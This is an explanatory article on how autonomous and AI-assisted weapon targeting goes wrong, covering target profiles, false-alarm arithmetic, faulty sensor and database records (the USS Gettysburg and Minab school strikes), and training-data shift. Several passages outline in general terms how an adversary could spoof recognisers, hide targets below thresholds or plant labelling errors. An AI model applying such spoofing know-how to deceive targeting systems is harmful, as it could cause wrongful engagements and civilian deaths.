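# Error and adversarial spoofing in autonomous weapon targeting: how data faults, coding errors and deliberate deception misdirect machines

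## How a weapon selects a target and what counts as an error

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Its sensors collect data, and its software compares the data with a target profile, the stored description of shape, heat, emission or behaviour that an object must match before the weapon attacks it. The principle is older than artificial intelligence. A land mine has a sensor, and its target profile is a minimum weight on the plate. Modern air defence systems and some drones use more detailed profiles, and many rely on software trained on examples to recognise objects.

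The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The user therefore depends on the weapon's target match, which can be wrong because of faulty data, a coding error or enemy deception.

### What separates an autonomous weapon from its neighbours

The crew of a remotely piloted drone watches video, picks the target and fires. The aircraft may hold its own course and height, but people decide on the attack. Software that only recommends targets sorts sensor data or intelligence, marks likely targets and passes the list to people, who then order a strike with a separate weapon. In *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), the UN Secretary-General listed decision support systems among the military uses of AI. Such software can mistake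 a bus for a missile launcher just as an autonomous weapon can. A person at least has a chance to notice the mistake before the strike, but people tend to accept what a machine proposes, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, but US policy classes it as semi-autonomous because a person identified the target beforehand, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains. Under the US definition, which the Pentagon renewed in January 2023, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

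A UN group of governmental experts has drafted its own definition. The December 2025 version describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target in advance. States argued at length about the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it in the text, partly to keep guided missiles out of the definition, while most other states held that selecting a target already includes identifying it (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a characterization that keeps all three verbs, according to a Greek press report (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). In November, states gave the experts two more years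 to develop an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

The chair explained what "select" means in practice when discussing the September text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation, such as "those tanks", they have selected the targets. The weapon selects if they instead give it a class of objects, such as "any tank in this valley", and leave it to determine which members of the class to strike.

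Who selects the target, a person or the weapon, can change during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation found by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still striking targets that a person chose. The answer matters less for the study of error than for the law, because once the search begins, the outcome depends on how well the drones recognize tanks.

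### One engagement, step by step

Take an air defence battery in automatic mode, with an object approaching from the sea.

1. **Sensing.** The radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. Most of what comes back is noise, along with reflections from waves, rain and birds.
2. **Detection.** The software marks an echo as a possible object when it stands out from the background by a set margin.
3. **Classification.** From the strength of the echo, the speed and the height, the software assigns the object to a type, such as missile, aircraft or bird.
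4. **Tracking and identification.** The software joins successive detections into a track, which gives course and speed, and tries to establish whose object it is. The usual aid is IFF, identification friend or foe, a coded radio exchange by which friendly craft identify themselves: the battery sends a challenge and a friendly aircraft answers with the right code.
5. **Comparison with the target profile.** The profile might require an object above a certain speed, below a certain height, heading for the defended site, with no friendly reply.
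6. **Release.** If every condition holds, the battery fires.

Whether a weapon tracks or classifies an object first depends on its sensor. A radar often has to track an object before classifying it, since speed is one of the best clues to what the object is, whereas a camera can classify an object from a single image and track it afterwards.

A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Enemy aircraft will not reply, and nor will airliners that lack the military codes or friendly jets with broken transponders.

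Each step uses the result of the previous one. When the software compares a track with the profile, it has only a label and a few numbers, and it cannot detect whether the label is wrong. If the tracker has merged the echoes of two aircraft and computed an impossible speed, the comparison may be correct and still lead to a launch at an airliner. This is a good reason to treat these weapons as "systems of systems", as *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) does, instead of looking at the AI component alone. The paper adds that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to problems in their data.

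Automation of the early steps goes back to the 1950s. The American SAGE network took in reports from radars around the edge of the United States, formed tracks automatically and showed its operators which defences could reach each one, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The operators then ordered the engagement. Later weapons could also carry out the last two steps themselves.

### Which weapons do this today, and where a person can step in

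Air defence was automated first because people have little time to act. A sea-skimming missile leaves a ship's crew seconds to react, and a large salvo presents more targets than people can handle one by one. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive therefore allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of manned bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, but did not allow them to target people. The operator switches on the automatic mode, monitors it, and can stop the engagement. This supervision is more useful the more seconds the operator has between the report of a target and the launch.

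Loitering munitions, one-way aircraft that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, leave more time. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. Its target profile is the signal of an enemy radar. A later model, the Mini Harpy, adds a camera, and an operator watching the video feed approves the strike and can stop it up to the last moment. The manufacturer also offers a "fully autonomous" mode (Kayser, 2021, *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*), but public material does not make clear what that mode involves.

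Some drones guide themselves over the last stretch of their flight. The pilot of an early Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, chose the target and gave up control only at the final dive. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, pilots picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue by computer vision if they lost the radio link. Most definitions of autonomous weapons would exclude these drones because a person chose the target. They are still relevant here because a drone that loses its lock in smoke and locks onto the wrong vehicle has made the same recognition error as a weapon that searched for the vehicle by itself.

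There is less public evidence of full autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Outside observers can rarely tell whether a weapon acted autonomously, because the same hardware can run with or without human control. Anduril markets its Altius drone as supervised by an operator, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target.

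A person can intervene when setting the profile, area and duration before launch, when approving a particular target, or when breaking off an attack. The last two need a working radio link, which electronic warfare can disrupt. The UN Secretary-General's report names this as a cause of the growing use of AI on board uncrewed aircraft. The earlier US directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from selecting any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

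### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A weapon's recognition can go wrong in two ways. It can report a target where there is none, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a target that is there, which is a miss. A wrong engagement is a separate error, in which the weapon attacks a person or object that the user did not intend to attack. A false alarm becomes a wrong engagement only if the weapon fires on it.

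A weapon can also attack the wrong thing when its recognition works perfectly. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Those conditions may fit objects that nobody wanted to hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to civilian use before the strike. A weapon told to attack that bus would identify it correctly and still hit a civilian object. For this reason, the Red Cross argues that states should confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status is much less likely to change between the order and the strike.

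Recognition software usually gives each object a score for how well it fits a target type. The weapon treats the object as a match if its score is above a set level, called the confidence threshold. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against known outcomes, on a mix of objects like the mix in the field.

Some harmless objects score higher than some real targets, so no threshold separates the two groups. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A ship's crew under missile attack will accept a low threshold, since one missed missile may sink the ship. For a munition that searches for vehicles near a town, a miss means a lost opportunity to strike, while a false alarm may kill civilians. People set the threshold before launch, and in doing so they decide who bears the risk.

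How many reports are right also depends on how rare targets are. Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of everything else. It then reports 9.5 targets correctly on average, along with 1% of 9,990 other objects, or about 100. Of roughly 109 reports, 9.5 are right, which is about 9%. In general, with *T* targets, *N* other objects, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*:

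share of reports that are right = *dT* / (*dT* + *fN*)

A weapon that is 95% or 99% accurate can therefore be wrong about ten of every eleven objects it selects as targets, because each of the 9,990 harmless objects is another chance for error.

The table shows the effect of changing the threshold for the same weapon, assuming that the scores of targets and of other objects follow two bell curves of equal width.

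| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct reports | False reports | Targets missed | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 99% | 9.9 | 500 | 0.1 | 2% |
| As in the example | 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| High | 0.1% | 81% | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Very high | 0.01% | 60% | 6.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 86% |

For most of its reports to be correct, the weapon has to miss four in ten targets. The surroundings matter as much as the threshold. Over open water with 10 warships and 10 other vessels, about 99% of the original weapon's reports are correct, because there are few other objects to mistake for a target. Kayser notes that weapon makers first applied autonomous targeting mainly at sea and in the air, where there are fewer other objects, and that land is harder because it has many civilians and civilian objects. A false alarm rate measured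 in one place is therefore a weak predictor of the share of correct reports in another.

If the weapon has to detect the same object on two separate looks before reporting it, and the errors on the two looks are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% while detection falls only to about 90%. Nine reports in ten would then be right. But independence is hard to achieve. A second look filters out radar noise, which changes from moment to moment, but a tractor whose outline resembles a launcher's will still resemble one on the second look.

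### Faults and deception

Error rates like these describe faults, which happen at random or because of circumstances. A component fails, fog weakens the thermal image, or a line of code mishandles a rare value. A fault may be frequent, and it may affect every weapon of a type on the same foggy morning, but nobody causes it deliberately. Testers can estimate how often it will occur if test conditions resemble those of use.

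A deceiver chooses the input that makes the system fail. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the 2012 US directive listed malfunctions, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Grouping them makes sense for the people under the weapon, since the result is the same, but deliberate deception can raise the error rate. A false alarm rate of 1% is an average over ordinary objects, which an enemy has no reason to present. If the enemy finds one shape that the weapon always mistakes for a tank, the false alarm rate for that shape is 100%, and the enemy can build as many copies as the budget allows. A second look does not help, because the copy looks the same each time.

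An enemy can also exploit a weapon's accidental weaknesses. Once it learns that a weapon fails in fog, for example, it can wait for fog. Hiding works on the same logic as imitation. In the example of 10,000 objects, suppose an enemy alters only the 10 real targets so that none of them reaches the threshold. The false alarm rate stays the same as in testing, so the weapon still produces 100 false reports, but it no longer produces any correct ones.

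## Faulty data from sensors, records and identification signals

An autonomous weapon's software can run exactly as its programmers intended and still select the wrong object because its data are bad. *Known Unknowns*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in May 2021, says that an autonomous system performs as intended only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data on which its makers developed and tested it. Armed conflict makes all of these conditions harder to meet, because smoke blocks the view, streets change from one day to the next, and the other side has good reasons to hide and mislead.

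In their overview of the institute's research, Spazian and colleagues list the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development data and the data encountered in use. Such differences can cause a trained recognition model to fail even when every sensor works. Incomplete, low-quality and false data can mislead any automatic weapon, including one that follows hand-written rules.

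### How data go bad

Data are incomplete when something relevant never reaches the software, for example because a wall hides half of a vehicle or a radio message fails to arrive. The software still has to produce an answer, so its programmers must decide in advance how it handles missing data. It can wait for more data, but there may be no time if a missile is on the way. It can reuse the last value it received, which may describe a truck that has since driven off. Or it can treat the lack of data as evidence, and conclude that no person is present because none was detected.

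Some people have proposed limiting fully autonomous weapons to attacking other machines, such as uncrewed drones, so that recognition errors would destroy only equipment. Holland Michel pointed out in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* that such a weapon may still attack people if it collects incomplete data about a building. For example, it might correctly identify a drone parked in a hangar but have no view of the mechanics working behind it, and its attack would kill them.

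Low-quality data are so noisy, blurred or lacking in detail that different objects look alike to the software. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* lists dust, smoke and vibration among the causes. Distance also reduces detail. A standing person who appears 18 pixels tall at 500 metres appears only four or five pixels tall to the same camera at 2 kilometres. At that size, a person, a post and a small tree can produce much the same patch of grey.

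In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented targeting software in a promotional video and claimed that it could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to Popular Science, the same video showed the software marking a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. The magazine treats this as a camera error but does not report the cause, and poor images and poor training would look the same on the screen. The claim about vehicles may still have been true, since software that separates tanks from buses well can still confuse people with trees. A success rate for one distinction is therefore little help in judging another. The company also chose what to show, and conditions in a parking lot are presumably easier than those in combat.

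False data are harder to notice because they can be complete and sharp. A rangefinder may be out of adjustment, or a record may describe a building as it was ten years ago. Popular Science describes a hypothetical algorithm that miscalibrates distance and moves a machine gun's crosshair from the front of a tank to a piece of playground equipment. Even a one-degree aiming error makes a weapon miss by about 35 metres at a range of 2 kilometres. The recognition software may have found a real tank and given it a high score, but that score measures only how well the object fits the target profile, not whether the gun is aimed at it.

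How easily a crew or a program can catch a fault depends on its kind. Software can report missing data if it has been programmed with what data to expect. Noise often lowers the confidence score, and the weapon then holds its fire. A false value doesn't trigger this safeguard, and usually only a second, independent source can expose it. An enemy who sends false signals exploits the same weakness.

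### Why these failures are certain but hard to foresee

When UNIDIR (2021) released the study, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". He calls such failures known unknowns, meaning that a user can know some failure will happen without knowing which one.

The argument that failures are inevitable starts from the limited sample of data on which engineers build and check a system. Battlefield conditions always vary more than the sample does. For example, ten conditions that affect an image, such as the light, the season, the dust in the air and the paint on the vehicles, can combine in almost ten million ways if each has five levels. No test programme covers more than a small part of these combinations. Most of the untested ones will probably cause no trouble, but some will,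 and with enough use the weapon will encounter one of them.

The failures are unforeseeable because testers never met the combination of conditions that causes them. If they had, they could have fixed the problem or warned the users. Popular Science gives two hypothetical examples. If tests show that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can look out for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators close together for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the attack.

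Holland Michel's word "unique" is disputable because ordinary guided missiles and aircraft also fail in ways their designers did not expect. His word "wide" is easier to defend. A land mine reacts only to weight, so nearly all its wrong engagements happen when something the user did not mean to kill, but heavy enough to trigger the mine, steps or drives on it. A weapon that interprets camera images takes in thousands of numbers at once, and far more combinations of them can cause it to make a mistake.

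Calling errors "inevitable" also does not specify how often they occur. A weapon that fails in one engagement out of ten and a weapon that fails in one out of a million will both fail eventually. Commanders therefore have good reason to expect errors, and lawyers face a hard question about who is responsible for a harm that was certain to happen eventually but unexpected when it did. Inevitability does not show that autonomous weapons err more often than soldiers, which would require error rates for both under similar conditions.

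### How one fault passes through several systems

Weapons seldom rely on their own sensors alone. A drone scouts the area, a planning program combines its report with others, and a commander decides where a weapon may search. In Popular Science, Holland Michel described a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data or spoofing, wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers relying on that rating would not necessarily know it was faulty, and in a fast-moving situation they might not have time to check it.

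Suppose five people are standing in a yard, and in clear air a drone has a 90% chance of detecting each of them. If the chances are independent, the drone misses all five about once in 100,000 passes. If smoke cuts the chance of detecting each person to 20%, the drone misses all five about one time in three (0.8 multiplied by itself five times is 0.33). In both cases it reports that it detected no people. That report is excellent evidence of an empty yard in clear air, but poor evidence in smoke. If the drone transmits only the number of people and not the smoke conditions, the next system in the chain cannot distinguish the two reports. Even in clear air, the 1-in-100,000 figure is too optimistic if the five people are sitting under one roof, since the roof hides all of them at once.

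The planning program now marks the area on its map as having few civilians. A commander who sees this decides that a false alarm there would do little harm, and allows an autonomous weapon to search the area with a low confidence threshold. The weapon finds a warm shape in the yard that fits its profile rather poorly, and attacks it. It would have ignored the shape with the higher threshold used near a town. Every component after the drone has worked as designed, so investigators who examined only the weapon would find nothing wrong with it.

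Soldiers might catch the error if they could see how the machine reached its conclusion, but often they cannot. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Popular Science that deep learning, the kind of AI behind most image recognition, is a "black box", and asked how a soldier could judge a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. Each step in the chain makes this harder, since the soldier at the end may see only a colored map and may not know that it is based on data from a drone's camera.

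Systems can also reinforce each other's errors. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions that create feedback loops, especially between autonomous systems in a swarm. For example, if one drone mistakenly reports a tank, its neighbours might lower their detection thresholds because a tank now seems more likely. If two of them then report the tank as well, the swarm has three reports that all stem from one mistake. Adding more sensors or backup systems helps only if their errors are independent. According to the UNIDIR paper, backups can also make the whole system more complex and its operators less watchful.

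### Identification signals: the USS Gettysburg

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at an American F/A-18F Super Hornet about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another Super Hornet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier and its escorts. The Gettysburg had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length.

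On a ship's radar, a jet coming in to land on a carrier resembles an anti-ship missile because both fly low and head for a ship, which helps explain the mistake. Crews therefore tell the two apart by IFF and by matching tracks from different sources, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* explains.

Both aids had been failing on the Gettysburg. Investigators found that IFF broke down intermittently. Sometimes the display showed stale replies or left out replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF. At other times the replies did not match up with the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft. When this happens, an aircraft may have answered correctly but still appear to have no friendly identification, because its reply is not attached to its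 track on the screen.

The second aid, Link 16, is a radio network on which friendly forces share their positions and what their sensors detect. The ship had repeatedly lost its connection in the days and hours before the shooting. That night, the Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing its missiles. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

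A crew can allow for a sensor it knows is broken. According to TWZ, reports of IFF failures had not gone up the chain of command properly, so the sailors on watch did not know that the system was not working. Defense-Aerospace describes crews who relied on their displays more than the quality of the data justified. As in the drone example, the next user received the data without the information about its quality.

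The Navy blamed the incident on a long pattern of rushed training as well as failed equipment in its 152-page investigation, according to Air Force Times (2025). The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's attack on Houthi targets. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or not followed. The investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

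It is fairly clear that the machines in this case gave the crew faulty identification data and that a person decided to fire. Aegis, the ship's combat system, automates much of the command and control of weapons, but the published accounts do not describe an automatic launch. The case is relevant to autonomous weapons only because the same faulty data could have led an air defence battery in automatic mode to fire on the jet. The captain had other information that pointed to a friendly aircraft and should have used it, whereas an automatic battery has only the inputs that its designers gave it.

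The Navy later found that the problem of getting IFF to work with other systems went beyond cruisers. An officer told reporters that it existed "across the board" and that the software needed correction. Another ship with the same fault would have been a poor check on the Gettysburg's identifications. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident to address deficiencies in Aegis.

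### Stored records: the school in Minab

Unlike IFF faults, which come and go within minutes, an outdated record can stay in a database for years and look as reliable as a new one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

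The land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the school had been open since 2016 and that a wall separated it from the base (The Times of Israel, *UN mission*). Commercial satellite images show the finished walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows bright paint, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

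The missiles hit the coordinates that people had given them. Officers at US Central Command had created those coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had provided, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings who spoke to The New York Times (2026). Two sources gave CNN the same account. The Defense Intelligence Agency referred questions to the Pentagon. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

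An analyst in the US intelligence services noticed the change as early as 2019 and logged remarks about it, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database. That database, which informs targeting, was therefore incomplete. The Red Cross's example of the bus that went back to civilian use involves the same difficulty, but here the military had almost a decade to learn of the change.

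A small rate of change adds up over such a period. Suppose that each year one in 500 sites on a military list turns to civilian use, and that nobody corrects the records. After nine years, about 18 entries on a list of 1,000 would be wrong. Reviewers could find most of these errors if they had time to compare each entry with recent images. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this war, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large attack shortened the time for finalizing targets. When an entry is wrong, a more accurate missile is more likely to hit the wrong building.

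The machine in this case was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data input and helps users plan and coordinate operations. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the Minab site went into Maven along with other potential targets, under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and eventually emerged among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The officials said that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in the system. They expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

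Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. This suggests the earlier version did less of this checking than some users believed.

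The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different failure. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts for this purpose. The article does not name the platform. If it was Maven, this account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which users waited for warnings that they had no clear reason to expect. If it was a different program, both accounts can be true, since people could have dismissed warnings from one system while relying on another for warnings that it did not give.

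Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, also did not review the site. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the building.

Nothing published so far shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military building, or that software chose it without human involvement. The link to an outdated record is much better supported. Several news organizations reported it, citing people briefed on the investigation. The UN mission, which used interviews, satellite images and videos, also found that the United States had failed to update its information on the school in its targeting databases. The sources on Maven are anonymous officials who said they could share only limited information. The Pentagon's report might settle the matter, but in October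 2026 Pentagon leaders intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

In both the Gettysburg and Minab cases, somebody knew of the fault beforehand, but the knowledge did not reach the people who decided to fire. Sailors had seen IFF break down for weeks, and an analyst had recorded the change at the school seven years before the strike. A weapon that selects its own targets would not necessarily have done worse in Minab, since an onboard camera might have detected the soccer pitch. That would have helped only if its designers had made signs of civilian use a reason to break off the attack. A weapon ordered to strike any building at a stored location would have repeated the error in the record.

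## Recognition models trained on the wrong data

A recognition model can misread even a sharp, up-to-date image if its training examples differ from what the weapon encounters in the field. This mismatch is the fourth common data problem in UNIDIR's overview.

### How engineers train and test a recogniser

Engineers start with images that people have labelled, for example "tank", "truck" or "nothing". For each image, the model computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A loss function then measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice is

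loss = −log *p*(correct label | image)

If the model gives "tank" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a tank, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A training program calculates the average loss over a batch of images, adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure defines a tank, so the model picks up whatever features of the images lower the loss.

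Training a recognition model takes a lot of labelled material. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting software used in the Iran war, began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Training one of its algorithms could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

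A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a model can recognise new ones, since a large model can memorise the images it was trained on. Engineers therefore test the finished model on images held back from training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes splitting the data at random into training and test sets as common practice.

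Suppose the model labels 950 of 1,000 held-out images correctly. Its accuracy on images of this kind is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. That margin covers only the chance variation from sampling 1,000 images. If every image came from three training grounds in July, the test images did too, and the score doesn't measure how well the model performs in January. If the images are frames from the same videos, the test may include near-copies of images the model trained on.

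### Why a good test score may not carry over

In Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, the problem takes the form of two probability distributions. P_train(*x*, *y*) is the chance of drawing an image *x* with the true label *y* from the source of the training data. P_use(*x*, *y*), which the paper writes as P_test, is the same chance in the place where the machine later works. Distribution shift means that

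P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*)

The held-out test estimates accuracy under the training distribution, P_train. A model might be right on 97% of images in clear weather and 40% of images in snow. If 2% of the test images show snow, its score is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 96%. In a winter campaign where 60% of the images show snow, the same model's accuracy is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 40%, or about 63%.

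Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night after training on daytime images. The images change, but the correct label for any given image does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

In label shift, the objects look the same as before but their proportions change. Suppose half the vehicles on a test range are tanks, but only one in a thousand is on a real road. Even if the detection and false alarm rates stay the same, a much smaller share of the weapon's tank reports will be correct, as in the earlier example of 10,000 objects.

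Concept shift is harder to deal with because the correct label for the same image changes. If an army starts moving troops in ordinary white vans, a picture of a white van may show a family's car one month and a military vehicle the next, and training a model on more pictures of vans cannot teach it to distinguish the two.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may also do badly on rare inputs even when the two distributions are identical, because a finite training set contains few examples of such inputs. A type of ambulance that appears three times in 10,000 images has almost no effect on the average loss or the test score.

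### Too few views, and wrong labels

Armed forces tend to have many images of one kind and few of others. They may have years of overhead satellite and drone imagery but few pictures taken from the side, because nobody needed them. A company that builds driverless cars can collect more images by sending out more cars with cameras, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles are much harder to get, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains.

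A change of terrain, like a change of viewing angle, can make a recognition model less accurate. Manson reports that the success rates of Maven models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In 2017, the first algorithms in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

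The armed forces sometimes throw away data they later need. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, but the team eventually obtained the P-8 data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared systems, buoys and ships.

Labels are another weak point. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a survey of the US Department of Defense in which 13% of active-duty personnel and 32% of civilian staff said their agency had the systems to label data effectively. The survey measured opinion, not the share of labels that are wrong.

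The damage from labelling mistakes depends on their pattern. If labellers make random mistakes on 5% of images, a model can still learn the right distinction from the other 95%. A perfect model would score only 95% on a test set with the same random mistakes, so engineers would see that there was a problem. But if the labellers all believe that any truck with a canvas cover is military, a model that learns this error will still score well, because the same people labelled the test images. The engineers get no warning, and the weapon treats a farmer's covered truck as a target. An enemy with access to the labels could plant such an error on purpose.

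### Learning the background instead of the target

If tanks in the training images usually stand on sand and trucks on asphalt, a model can reduce its training error just as well by detecting sand as by detecting a gun barrel. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that recognises cooking items partly by the kitchen around them and so fails to recognise a pan on a sofa.

The best-known military example is MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images that US military researchers gathered in the 1990s. This kind of radar combines many echoes received along the sensor's path into an image. Each MSTAR image shows one parked vehicle and the ground around it. The researchers mostly imaged each type of vehicle at its own spot, so the ground, or "clutter", differs from type to type. When later researchers masked out the vehicles, classifiers given only the clutter could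 still identify the vehicle type much more often than by guessing.

The usual test on MSTAR does not show whether a classifier recognises the vehicles or the ground around them. The test images show the vehicles from a slightly different radar angle than the training images but mostly on the same ground, so a classifier may score well by recognising either or a mixture of both. To find out which, testers have to move the vehicles or swap the backgrounds.

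People often illustrate the problem with an older story about an army that trained a neural network to spot hidden tanks. The network seemed to work perfectly, but then someone noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognize the weather. The story is probably a legend, since its versions differ on the country, the decade and what the network learned to detect, and nobody has produced the original experiment. The radar studies are much better evidence that this kind of mistake happens.

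The fall from 70% to 30% in the Philippines may have the same cause, but the published account does not prove it. Jungle also hides people and reduces the contrast between them and their surroundings, which would make recognition harder even for a model that had learned only the shape of a person.

### Synthetic images

Where real images are missing, engineers can make artificial ones, known as synthetic data. These images come with correct labels because the program that draws a tank also records that it drew one. Engineers can also choose the angle, weather and light. Mantellassi notes in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* that armed forces can use synthetic data to show objects from new angles and in new conditions.

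How much new information synthetic images add depends on how engineers make them. A generator that learns from existing photographs reproduces their patterns. If all of them show a launcher from the side, the generator can only produce a plausible guess at the launcher's roof. A simulation built from the launcher's measured dimensions can show the roof correctly because the measurements provide information that the photographs lack.

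Simulations leave out details that appear in real images. Real thermal images show exhaust heat on the ground behind a vehicle, mud that cools one side of it, and flaws of the particular sensor. Real radar images contain speckle and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and a nearby wall. A model trained on clean simulated images may depend on crisp edges that no real sensor produces. Mixing simulated and real images can also cause errors. If most of the launchers in a training set are simulated and most of the trucks are real, the model can separate them by the look of the simulation rather than by features of the vehicles.

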